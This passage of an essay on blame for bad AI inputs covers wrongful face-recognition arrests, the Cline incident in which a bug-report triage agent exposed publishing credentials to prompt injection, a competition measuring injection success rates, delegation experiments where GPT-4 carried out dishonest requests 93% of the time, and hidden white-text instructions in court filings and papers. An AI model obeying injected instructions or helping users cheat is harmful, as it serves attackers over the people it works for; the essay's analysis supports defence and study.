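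The detectives in the Harrelson search deliberately used a photo of somebody else, and their unit presented such searches as a technique. The search was careless even if the man they arrested was guilty, because the photo contained no information about his face. The department sensibly told officers that a match was only a lead, but a later check cannot always correct a bad input. For example, an analyst who has only a sketch to compare with the candidates cannot tell where the sketch differs from the real face.

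Some places have since made rules about the images themselves. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.080* (2020) bars police from using face recognition to identify someone from a sketch, and from substantively manipulating an image in a way the software's provider did not intend. It also bars them from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest.

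Poor photographs are a more ordinary problem than celebrity lookalikes. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how Detroit police investigated the theft of several watches in 2018. They had the state police search for a match to a blurry still from the store's video. The search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams, who had been nowhere near the store. Police held him for 30 hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest due to a false match.

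A more recent lawsuit shows how several people can contribute to one error. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a police officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, used a cell phone to photograph a screen showing a restaurant's security footage. The lead investigator had the footage but sent other agencies the phone pictures. A sheriff's sergeant ran a face search with them without assessing their quality, then reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The number measured how similar the software found the two faces, not the probability that they belonged to the same person. Police arrested Dillon, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

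If these allegations are true, the three officers were not equally careless. The phone picture was a reasonable way to illustrate a report, and the officer who took it may not have expected anyone to search with it. The investigator passed on a poor copy despite having a better one. The sergeant was responsible for running or overseeing such searches, so he or she should have known that low resolution, shadows and a turned head make them less reliable.

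Their employers may also have been careless. The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Beach police had no rules on when or how to assess a probe image. The training materials for a database that the sheriff's office uses warned about poor images but set no minimum quality. Without a standard, an officer can notice that a face is in shadow but has to guess how much shadow is too much.

Other recent cases are mostly about what police did with a face recognition match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue the detective who had him arrested for check fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." At this stage of the case, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which often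 protects US officials from such suits. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a complaint that police in North Dakota also relied on an uncorroborated match when they accused a woman, who spent six months in jail.

Police leaders do not necessarily dispute the principle. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff and a defendant in Dillon's case, told local news he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. Officers who do it anyway may not have learned the rule. Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) explains that in a wrongful-arrest suit in Reno, Nevada, the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers, so the question is whether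 the department, rather than one officer, was careless.

Requiring corroboration helps only if the corroboration is independent. Police often show a witness the matched photo among several others. But the facial recognition software picked that person for looking like the culprit, so an honest witness may well pick them too. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. In more than half of them, a witness chose the wrong person from such a lineup. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

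These rules reduce the harm from a bad probe image, but most of them concern the officer who acts on the match. Someone who carelessly submits a bad image has little to fear if a colleague makes the arrest. Washington's law is better in this respect because it also limits what the person preparing the image may submit.

### Careless curation

A curator's mistakes can take much longer to discover. Sambasivan and colleagues call data problems that compound and cause harm later, often after a system is in use, *data cascades*. Of the people they interviewed in 2020, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

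| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differed from the training data | 54.7% | A model trained on clean images missed eye disease when there were specks of dust on the image |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model for predicting poaching learned from data that left out most of the attacks |
| The people involved had conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers left a GPS app on the wrong setting |
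| Organizations documented data poorly | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data collection |

The percentages describe this group, not the industry, because the researchers recruited people partly through personal contacts. They also interviewed the people who built the systems, not the nurses or rangers who collected the data, and a nurse might have given a different account of why a recording was too short.

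The poaching project is a good test of negligence. After the team deployed its model, rangers told them that the predicted locations were wrong. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The rangers had few resources, and bad predictions could have led them to over-patrol some areas while poachers moved to others. Before training the model, a reasonable curator who knew little about poaching would have asked the rangers what was missing from the records. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, several teams worked with experts, but mostly to collect data or to deal with problems after they arose.

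Many developers had never learned to prepare data. University courses tended to use small, clean datasets, and a computer science professor said that people in the field received no training in data collection. This partly excuses them. A developer who has not studied eye disease may not know how dust affects a scan, but they know they lack that training, so it is careless to decide alone which scans to include when they could ask an eye doctor.

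Employers and clients gave curators little encouragement to check their data. Interviewees said that building models brought publications and jobs, while work on data was slow and hard to get credit for. Clients expected "magic" and often would not pay for good data. If a curator asks for a month to check the data and the company refuses, the company is the careless one. Cascades are also easier to foresee now than at the time of the interviews. Some took two or three years to appear, so an early developer might honestly have been surprised by one, but developers who start a similar project today can read about them first.

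Later research suggests that careful checking has also become harder. An engineer in automated driving told Gopinath and colleagues that a road marking in the wrong place can pass the automatic checks, and that there are too many markings for people to inspect them all. The engineer's team therefore trains a model on the labeled data and rechecks places where the model's predictions differ greatly from the labels. This finds mistakes that nobody would have had time to find by hand. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so if most labelers made a certain mistake, the model will probably make it too, and the comparison will miss it. A team takes reasonable care if it also has people check a random sample, because relying on the model alone ignores a weakness that engineers know about.

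### The Cline incident

People can also be careless with inputs by trusting text from strangers. Cline makes an AI coding assistant and keeps its code on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss software. Anyone with a GitHub account can send the company a bug report.

On December 21, 2025, Cline set up Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort these reports, according to the company's *Post-mortem* (2026). Any GitHub user could start the process by filing a report, and the model could run commands. This left Cline open to *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions that someone has written into the data it reads. A malicious report could have led the model to run commands that eventually exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

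Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the problem and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not address the report until February 9, when Khan made the problem public. The company removed the sorting tool within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. One of these was a token for npm, a service developers use to download software. Someone deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one kept working. On February 17 an unknown person used it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's software.

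Cline's account does not name the employees involved, so one person may have done several of the things in this table.

| Person | Act | At fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever set up the sorting tool | Let strangers' text reach a model that could run commands | Yes |
| Whoever handled security reports | Left Khan's report unaddressed for 39 days | Yes, or the managers were if nobody had this job |
| Adnan Khan | Reported the problem privately, then published it | No |
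| Whoever replaced the credentials | Deleted the wrong token | Slightly, since this looks like a slip |
| Whoever checked the replacement | Relied on a web page that did not list the exposed token | Somewhat |
| The attacker | Published the unauthorized version | Yes, more than anyone else |

The company's most serious failure was leaving the report unaddressed. Until January 1, the person who set up the tool could say they had not noticed the danger, but after that the company had a description of it. Cline has since said it is setting up a formal process for such reports, with deadlines and active monitoring of the channels where they arrive. If nobody was monitoring those channels before, whoever ran the company without assigning that job is more at fault than an employee who missed a message.

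Even careful people can delete the wrong token when they are in a hurry. The check afterward was too weak. The web page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. Testing whether the old token still works is more reliable, and Cline now requires checks on the credential itself. The company was also responsible for the hurry. If it had acted on the report in early January, its employees could have replaced the credentials calmly and without public attention.

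Khan gave Cline more than five weeks before he made the weakness public, which counts against blaming him for disclosing it. A longer wait would have protected users only if Cline had been working on a fix. Khan also said, in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), that he had tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's project and had not openly tested it on the project itself.

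The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads. Its only change was to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. A security researcher rated the overall impact as low. Users were lucky, because someone with the same token could have sent them malicious code, and nothing Cline had done by then would have prevented it. The limited harm reduces how much the company has to make up for, but it does not make its earlier conduct more careful.

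### Whether an attacker's act excuses the builder

A careless builder might reply that the attacker caused the harm and bears all the blame, because a deliberate act by someone else breaks the connection between an earlier mistake and its result. This reply has some appeal, since the attacker knew what they were doing and could have stopped, while nobody at Cline wanted a stranger to publish its software.

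If a decorator working alone in a client's house goes out for an hour and leaves the front door open, and a thief takes the jewelry, the thief is more to blame than the decorator. But the decorator cannot use the thief as an excuse, because thieves are the main reason for closing the door.

The reply works better when the precaution had a different purpose. Suppose the clinic's clerk mistypes a patient's phone number. A swindler steals the clinic's records, calls the number and defrauds the stranger who answers. The clerk should have typed the number correctly so that the clinic could reach the patient. That precaution was not meant to protect strangers from fraud, so the clerk is not to blame for the fraud. Negligence law similarly requires the harm to fall within the scope of the duty.

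Cline's case resembles the open door. The reason to limit what a bug report can trigger is that a stranger may write one with bad intentions. The company accepts this, and wrote that giving a model such power over untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access," the ability to run commands on the company's machines.

Builders cannot be expected to prevent every crime, and some precautions are not worth the trouble, but this one was easy. Cline could remove the tool in half an hour, and it has since decided that any future automation of this kind will only be able to read, not run commands. Sorting bug reports more slowly or less conveniently would have been well worth it to keep strangers away from the company's credentials.

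The AI Incident Database lists Cline both among those that deployed the system and among those it harmed. That harm does not excuse the company, and others who were harmed can still complain that it left its inputs unguarded.

The same reasoning applies when the later act is careless rather than criminal. One reason to check a probe image is that an investigator may trust a bad match. If the allegations in Dillon's case are true, the sergeant is still to blame even though the investigator, who was also at fault, decided to seek a warrant.

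### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Cline also wrote that the attack used existing techniques in a new combination, and that the industry was still learning to defend against it. If this means the attack was unforeseeable, it would be a valid excuse, since people are negligent only about harms they could have foreseen.

The excuse fails because people can be careless without foreseeing the harm in detail. A decorator who leaves the door open is careless even without knowing which thief will come or what they will take. An engineer who connects a model to strangers' text needs to foresee only that someone may write instructions in it and that the model may follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of such attacks to papers from 2022 and 2023 and cites demonstrations against real products from 2024 onward.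 By December 2025, someone building a tool like Cline's should have known about the danger.

Dziemian and colleagues published results in March 2026 that show how common the weakness was. They held a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which people tried to manipulate AI agents by planting text in emails, web pages, code files and similar material. For most of the tasks, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

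Half a percent may sound safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 will work is

1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders may notice many strange messages. The calculation still shows why a builder should not rely only on the model's refusals.

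Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on how often attacks of this kind succeed in practice. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker usually cannot. Attacks on coding tasks, the closest to Cline's, had the lowest success rate, at 2.5%. But attacks also had to stay hidden to count as successes, so the rates exclude some cases in which the agent took the harmful action. An attacker who only wants a credential may not care whether anyone notices afterward.

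Nobody at Cline could have read these results in December 2025, so they aren't evidence of what its engineers knew, but they show that the danger was not limited to one model. Newer models have replaced those in the competition, and some resist attacks better. When the researchers reused attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Builders today may reasonably expect fewer successful attacks, but they have even less excuse than Cline's engineers did for expecting none, because they can read these results.

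### Why ordinary authors have no duty to protect AI readers

Outside doctors who write to the clinic also supply text that an AI system reads. Suppose one of them begins a letter, "Please disregard everything I sent you last month." The doctor means only some test results that belonged to someone else. A human reader would check what had arrived last month, but the system might take the sentence as a command and ignore the patient's earlier symptoms along with the test results.

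The doctor was not careless. The sentence is normal in a letter between colleagues, and the doctor may not know that software will read the letter. Even a doctor who does know cannot tell which model the clinic uses, what it has permission to do, or which phrases it will misinterpret. The clinic can find out all of this. It can also test the tool on old letters, restrict what the tool does with new ones, or have a person read the new ones first.

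A general duty to make writing safe for AI systems to read would apply to almost everyone who sends an email or runs a website. They would have to anticipate every system that might read their words, including systems that do not exist yet, and most of them gain nothing when an AI system reads their writing. The few organizations that connect AI systems to other people's text choose to do so and expect to benefit, so it is fairer and more practical to expect them to take the precautions, whatever further duties a statute may impose.

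Ordinary authors keep the duties they already had. A doctor owes the patient an accurate letter, and leaving out chest pain would be negligent, whoever reads the letter. Authors can also agree to new duties. If the clinic tells doctors that a tool reads their letters and asks them to put urgent symptoms under a separate heading, a doctor who agrees should try to remember to do it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who add instructions to their own product information so that a shopper's AI assistant will promote the product. They argue that permission to publish such information does not give the seller authority to direct the shopper's assistant. This counts against people who plant instructions on purpose, as some have done in court filings and research papers, but it also protects innocent authors. Bug reports, for example, often include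 the command that made a program crash. If an AI system reads such a report and runs the command, the person at fault is whoever let the system treat a stranger's text as instructions.

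## Intent: shaping inputs to steer the result

Some people prepare data so that an AI system will produce a result they could not openly ask for. They differ from a clerk who forgets to enter chest pain but still wants the clinic's tool to rank patients correctly. An outside doctor might hide a line of white text in a referral letter that tells the tool to put a friend at the top of the queue. A curator might leave out past cases in which uninsured patients were urgent, so that the tool learns to favor patients who bring in more money.

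Trying to influence a result is not wrong in itself. Curators choose data for what a model will learn from it, and a doctor who writes "please see her this week" hopes to move the patient up the queue. But a dishonest doctor or curator depends on somebody not noticing. The doctor could not openly ask the nurse to put a friend ahead of sicker patients, and a curator who left out cases to steer the result could not tell the clinic why they were missing.

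### Why an indirect route is no excuse

People who cause harm indirectly are often less to blame for it, because they may not have known where their act would lead or someone else may have freely chosen to carry it further. Neither excuse applies to the doctor, who wrote the hidden line to move the friend up the queue. The tool cannot share the blame as a nurse who agreed to a corrupt request would. Whoever let the tool follow instructions in letters may have been careless, as Cline was, but that does not excuse the doctor.

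The curator is responsible even though the result is uncertain. Leaving out 200 cases may change the rankings only slightly, and the curator cannot name a single patient who will wait longer, but this is uncertainty only about how well the plan will work. Someone who turns a road sign around does not know which drivers will take the wrong road either, and is still responsible for misleading those who do.

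### The die-roll experiments

Cheating through a machine may still feel less bad than cheating in person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, argue that dishonesty has a "moral cost" because people dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. A vague instruction reduces this because the person never has to state the lie and can plausibly deny having meant it.

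The researchers tested this with a common measure of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents in total, while someone who always reported a six would get 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report them. The second group wrote rules for which number the machine would report for each possible roll. The third chose one of three datasets to train the machine. The reports in the first dataset always matched the rolls, those in the second were sometimes too high, and those in the third were always six. The fourth group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

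Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that participants in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and the results for those groups include only the people who did.

| Method of reporting | Honest participants (approximate) | 95% confidence interval, Study 1 | 95% confidence interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
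| Writing rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The people who chose a dataset did on a small scale what a curator does. Each dataset showed ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate how programmers look at only part of their data. Even so, when the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common answer was correct. People who picked the third dataset could therefore tell that the machine would lie for them, although they never had to write "report a six when I roll a two."

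The results fit the explanation that people lie more when they feel less guilty about it, but they do not fully establish it, because the researchers varied the method of reporting rather than how guilty people felt. To the researchers' surprise, honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, even though they had to spell out every lie. Perhaps making one dishonest decision in advance is easier than lying on each roll. The researchers had also predicted that more people would use the machine when it allowed vague instructions, but about half used it whatever the method. So people seem to take advantage of deniability when they have it, but not to seek it out.

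A later experiment in the series suggests that using a machine can also remove a safeguard, the chance that a human agent will refuse. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or an AI model to report the rolls. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human agents carried out fully dishonest requests 42% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. The people who refused did so even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. Newer models may refuse more often, but someone who cheats through compliant software avoids a colleague who might have refused, and if anything bears more of the responsibility as a result.

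Because Study 1 assigned people to groups at random, it is good evidence that the method of instruction itself affects how often people cheat. It is much weaker evidence about professional curators, who choose among thousands of examples and often can't predict their effect as easily. Curators also usually earn a salary rather than a few cents for each false report, and they have colleagues and reputations. These differences could reduce cheating. But a curator may stand to gain far more than 25 cents, and cheating is easier to hide in a large dataset than in three small ones. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many curators would cheat.

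Still, the experiments suggest an easy precaution. The clinic tool's company could ask its curators to write down what the model should learn from the data and why they excluded any cases. A curator who wanted to favor insured patients would then have to either say so or lie in writing.

### A hidden instruction in Connecticut

In 2026, courts in the United States and Brazil had to decide how to respond to people who hid instructions in legal documents. The American case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, began as a privacy and discrimination lawsuit. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, filed a motion on July 24 asking for a default judgment against the company. The motion contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reading it to agree with the filing. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the text was also meant to reverse a clerk's earlier denial of a similar request.

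Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reviewing the case on paper, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). On July 31 the court announced a hearing and warned the parties against concealing text. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Elliott filed documents with more hidden text on August 3 and 4. This time the hidden text was a greeting and a link to a video rather than instructions.

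The judge ruled on August 6 that Elliott may continue the lawsuit but must file everything on paper. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the reasoning. A court filing is a message to the judge and the other side, and both must be able to trust that they are seeing what the filer wrote. Spader compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court, which the other side cannot answer. He added that Elliott could have addressed any AI system in visible words, so hiding the text was itself evidence of a bad purpose.

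Elliott said the text was an audit to find out whether the court was using AI, and that the later messages were jokes. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that either no AI system read the filing and nobody would ever discover the text, or one did and the audit succeeded.

This leaves out a third possibility, that an AI system would follow the instruction and somebody at the court would rely on its answer. Elliott would then have won the motion unfairly. Someone who only wanted to detect AI could have instructed it to include an unusual word in its answer, which would have favored neither side. An auditor would also have had little reason to continue after the court found the text and announced a hearing. The judge did not believe the explanation.

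Connecticut had introduced rules about AI in court documents only two months earlier. According to *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026), anyone who signs a filing now vouches that they have independently checked any citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. Such rules respond to lawyers who submitted cases that a chatbot had invented. Spader pointed out that a duty to check an AI system's output does not cover someone who manipulates its input, so he relied on the older duties of good faith and candor and on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. Courts would still do well to mention hidden text in their rules, because people without lawyers may not know what those older duties require.

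### A hidden instruction in Brazil

The Brazilian case was an employment claim in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the worker's lawyers had put white text in the opening petition. The text told any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other instructions it received. A judge does not contest a petition, so the text seems to have been meant mainly for software used by the employer's lawyer. The employer never responded to the claim.

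Accounts differ on how the court found the text. Sagin says the court noticed irregularities in the document and changed the color of the type. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labor courts use to help draft rulings. If Marques is right, AI tools can help expose hidden instructions meant to manipulate such tools.

On May 12, 2026, the court fined two lawyers a total of 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250, and notified the bar association. The worker still won part of the claim. Brazilian law normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection covers legitimate legal work, not sabotage of the court. He did not fine the client, because drafting the petition was the lawyers' job and the client had neither the technical knowledge nor direct access to the text.

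That was a sensible way to treat a case with several contributors. The worker stood to benefit from the hidden text and the petition was in the worker's name, but neither fact shows that the worker knew about the text or controlled it. If the lawyers had explained the trick and the worker had approved it, the worker would have been to blame as well.

More cases followed in Brazil. In July, PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026) reported that the bar association in Paraíba had suspended two lawyers while it investigated suspected hidden commands. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a regional labor court, found that an appeal contained hidden text telling software to grant every request, so it imposed a fine and called for disciplinary and criminal inquiries. By October, the problem had reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre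 de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia (2026) in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*.

In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a body within the courts of Minas Gerais, calls prompt injection inherently intentional and a form of procedural fraud, in contrast to careless use of AI. This is true of the person who writes the hidden instruction, but not necessarily of everyone who files it. A junior lawyer might reuse a template without knowing that a colleague had put white text at the bottom. Elliott gave a similar explanation for one of the two July filings, saying that part of the text was there because of a copying mistake. The explanation was weak because Elliott had also written the original, but it could be a good excuse for someone who had not.

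### Whether a failed attempt deserves the same blame

Spader wrote that his court does not use AI to review filings, so Elliott's instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader did use AI for other tasks, translating the Brazilian decision with Google's Gemini and checking his authorities with a legal research company's AI features. Elliott's opponent, however, might have used AI to read the motion, and Spader held that trying to mislead any tool a reader might use was itself wrong.

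The instruction might have failed even if the court had used AI. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which recommended denying it. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was a single test of one chatbot, and other systems might have responded differently.

The Parauapebas court likewise held that the offense is complete once someone files the hidden command, whether or not it achieves anything. However, it set the fine at half the legal maximum, and according to Sagin this was partly because the text had done no concrete harm.

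There is a good argument for blaming failed and successful attempts equally. Suppose two lawyers file identical hidden instructions. One judge uses software that follows the instructions, and the other reads everything on paper. The lawyers made the same choice for the same reason, and neither knew or controlled how the judge worked. If blame depends on what people know and control, both lawyers deserve equal blame.

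Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame supports this answer. Suppose each lawyer thought there was a 50% chance that software would read the filing and, if it did, a 20% chance that the hidden text would change the ruling. Each lawyer's degree of blame for an unfair ruling is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, whatever happens afterward. The lawyers should not take comfort in the low number, because the measure ignores intention, and they took a small chance because it was the best they had.

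Many people nevertheless feel that the successful lawyer has done something worse, a puzzle philosophers call *moral luck*. The successful lawyer does have more to answer for, because someone unfairly lost a case and is owed an apology, compensation and a new hearing, while the other lawyer's opponent lost little. The two lawyers seem equally at fault but owe different things to different people. A court can reasonably give both the same punishment and make only the successful one pay for the damage.

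The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* labels the case a hazard rather than an incident because no harm resulted. Without the same distinction, that label might look too lenient, but it is a reasonable way to keep statistics about harm and has no bearing on how much Elliott was at fault. The attempt still burdened the court, which had to hold a hearing and write a 14-page decision about it.

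### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have used the same trick on *peer review*, in which other researchers judge whether a journal or conference should accept a paper. They hid instructions in their papers telling AI systems to write a favorable review. In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared this scientific misconduct. Its reviewers were not supposed to use AI to write reviews, but ICML argued that this does not excuse the author, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are forbidden to take bribes (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

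In the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), one author defended hidden prompts by comparing them to hot sauce that you put in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it. The argument is that a hidden prompt, like the hot sauce, has no effect unless somebody breaks the rules.

The comparison fails because hot sauce benefits the owner of the lunch only by discouraging the thief, whereas a hidden request for praise rewards the author if the reviewer breaks the rules. The request can also hurt other authors, who are competing for places at the conference and have done nothing wrong. Some conferences now allow reviewers limited use of AI, so the prompt could also mislead a reviewer who is following the rules.

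ICML's analogy to bribery is better but inexact. A reviewer who accepts a bribe knows that the review is corrupt, but one who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know that the author has tampered with the answer, so a hidden prompt is more like rigging a scale than paying the person who reads it. This does not weaken ICML's argument, which rests only on the principle that one person's misconduct does not justify another's. The reviewer is at fault for handing the work to a chatbot, the author is at fault for corrupting it, and neither fault reduces the other.

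The author interviewed on the blog had added the prompt without consulting the paper's co-authors, who accepted it only after the conference had rejected the paper. When the paper was submitted, the co-authors were in the same position as the worker in Parauapebas. They showed poor judgment by approving of the prompt later, but their approval could not have caused it to be added.

### How ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers

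The 2025 statement made an exception for hidden prompts meant to detect whether reviewers are using AI. In 2026 the organizers of ICML used such prompts. ICML had two reviewing policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using large language models, while Policy B let them use one to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The conference assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. It warned that it could reject a reviewer's own papers for violations.

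*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers enforced the policy. They made a list of 170,000 phrases, randomly chose two for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's file for any AI model to include both in its review. There are more than 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer would almost never use the right two by chance. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

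They found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, whom authors had designated to review other papers so that the conference would consider their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers these reviewers were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper. The announcement originally gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506, which the organizers corrected on March 26.

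The method mostly caught people who had copied a chatbot's answer with few changes. Someone who rewrote the review or noticed the hidden text could easily avoid detection. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under Policy A admitted to using a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organizers flagged 506 people, about 3% of all the conference's reviewers. These figures are not directly comparable, because many reviewers were under Policy B and not everyone answered the survey. Still, most of those who broke the rule very likely escaped detection, including some who took more trouble to hide it.

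Other researchers have criticized the practice, which NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also adopted. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey calls it a "poor mechanism" that will not solve the bigger problems with peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure." Her complaint resembles Elish's point about crumple zones. An overworked reviewer may deserve some sympathy, but the complaint is less convincing here because ICML's reviewers had accepted the rule and could easily have followed it by writing the review themselves.

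A more practical objection is that a reviewer who finds the hidden text may think the author put it there and mark the paper down for cheating. The NeurIPS organizers had to tell reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize individual papers. A reviewer who lowers the score without reporting the text would harm an innocent author, who might never find out. Conferences could largely prevent this by telling all reviewers in advance that the organizers have added hidden text to some papers, although this would also make the text easier to avoid.

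Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible." He and the other organizers also argue that peer review depends on trust, so a conference has to act when people break rules they have agreed to. They did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad or that the reviewers meant any harm. Their caution was justified, because in the experiment Dudík reports, the choice between the two policies had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But many people under both policies broke the rules, so this result does not show that AI-written reviews are harmless. The result also would not matter to authors who had asked the conference to keep their papers away from AI.

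Co-authors on the rejected papers have the strongest complaint. Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026) explains that every submission needed at least one author to serve as a reviewer. If that person broke the rules, the whole paper was rejected, so a student might have lost a year's work because a senior author was in a hurry. ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so co-authors could not look up whether their colleague was allowed to use AI or check whether the colleague had used it.

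The organizers could answer that they were enforcing a condition of entry. If a paper gets a review only because one of its authors reviews other papers honestly, a paper whose author cheats has not met that condition. This is a fair reason to reject the paper, but not to think worse of the co-authors, who didn't know about the cheating and couldn't control it. A fairer penalty might bar only the person who broke the rule and let the co-authors keep the paper in the conference if one of them took over the reviews.

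### What makes hidden text wrong

ICML condemned hidden instructions in 2025 but hid thousands of them itself in 2026. Three features could make hidden text wrong: its purpose, its concealment from people entitled to know about it, and the writer's lack of authority. Comparing them helps to decide whether ICML was consistent.

| Hidden text | Purpose | Concealed from | Authority over the process |
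|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott's instruction | To win a motion | The judge and the other side | No |
| Elliott's later messages | A joke, according to Elliott | The judge and the other side | No |
| The Parauapebas instruction | To weaken the defense | The employer and the court | No |
| An author's request for praise | To get a paper accepted | Reviewers, organizers and other authors | No |
| ICML's phrases | To detect banned use of AI | Reviewers | Yes |

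Whether hidden text is wrong depends on what is hidden and from whom. Concealment alone doesn't make it wrong, since websites routinely include invisible descriptions of pictures for blind visitors. The judge and the other party were entitled to know everything Elliott put before the court. ICML also hid its phrases, but reviewers who had promised not to use AI were not entitled to know how the organizers would check.

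A good purpose does not always justify hidden text. Suppose the outside doctor believes that the clinic's tool underrates chest pain, and hides an instruction to move a patient up. The doctor may be right about the tool, but the nurse will see a high ranking without knowing the reason, and another patient will wait longer. The doctor could have telephoned the clinic instead. The act is still wrong, though the doctor is less blameworthy than one who does it to help a friend.

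Having authority over the inputs does not justify secretly steering the result either. The company's curator is entitled to choose the training cases, but not to use that authority to secretly favor insured patients. The same applies to a court employee who sets up an AI system to side with one party. Authority can even make things worse, because other people have less reason to check.

Hidden text is therefore wrong mainly when someone uses it to influence a decision and conceals this from people entitled to know. Authority helps determine who those people are and who may run secret checks. Purpose affects how serious the wrong is. Elliott's hidden greeting was improper, but much less serious than the instruction because it contained no request.

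By this test, ICML was consistent. Its phrases did not ask for a better or worse review, and they affected only software that the reviewers had agreed not to use. The organizers would have failed the test if they had told the software to recommend rejection. A suspicious litigant who hid a request for one unusual word would be somewhere in between. The request would be a real audit and favor neither side, but litigants have no authority to run secret tests on a court, and they can ask openly whether the court uses AI.

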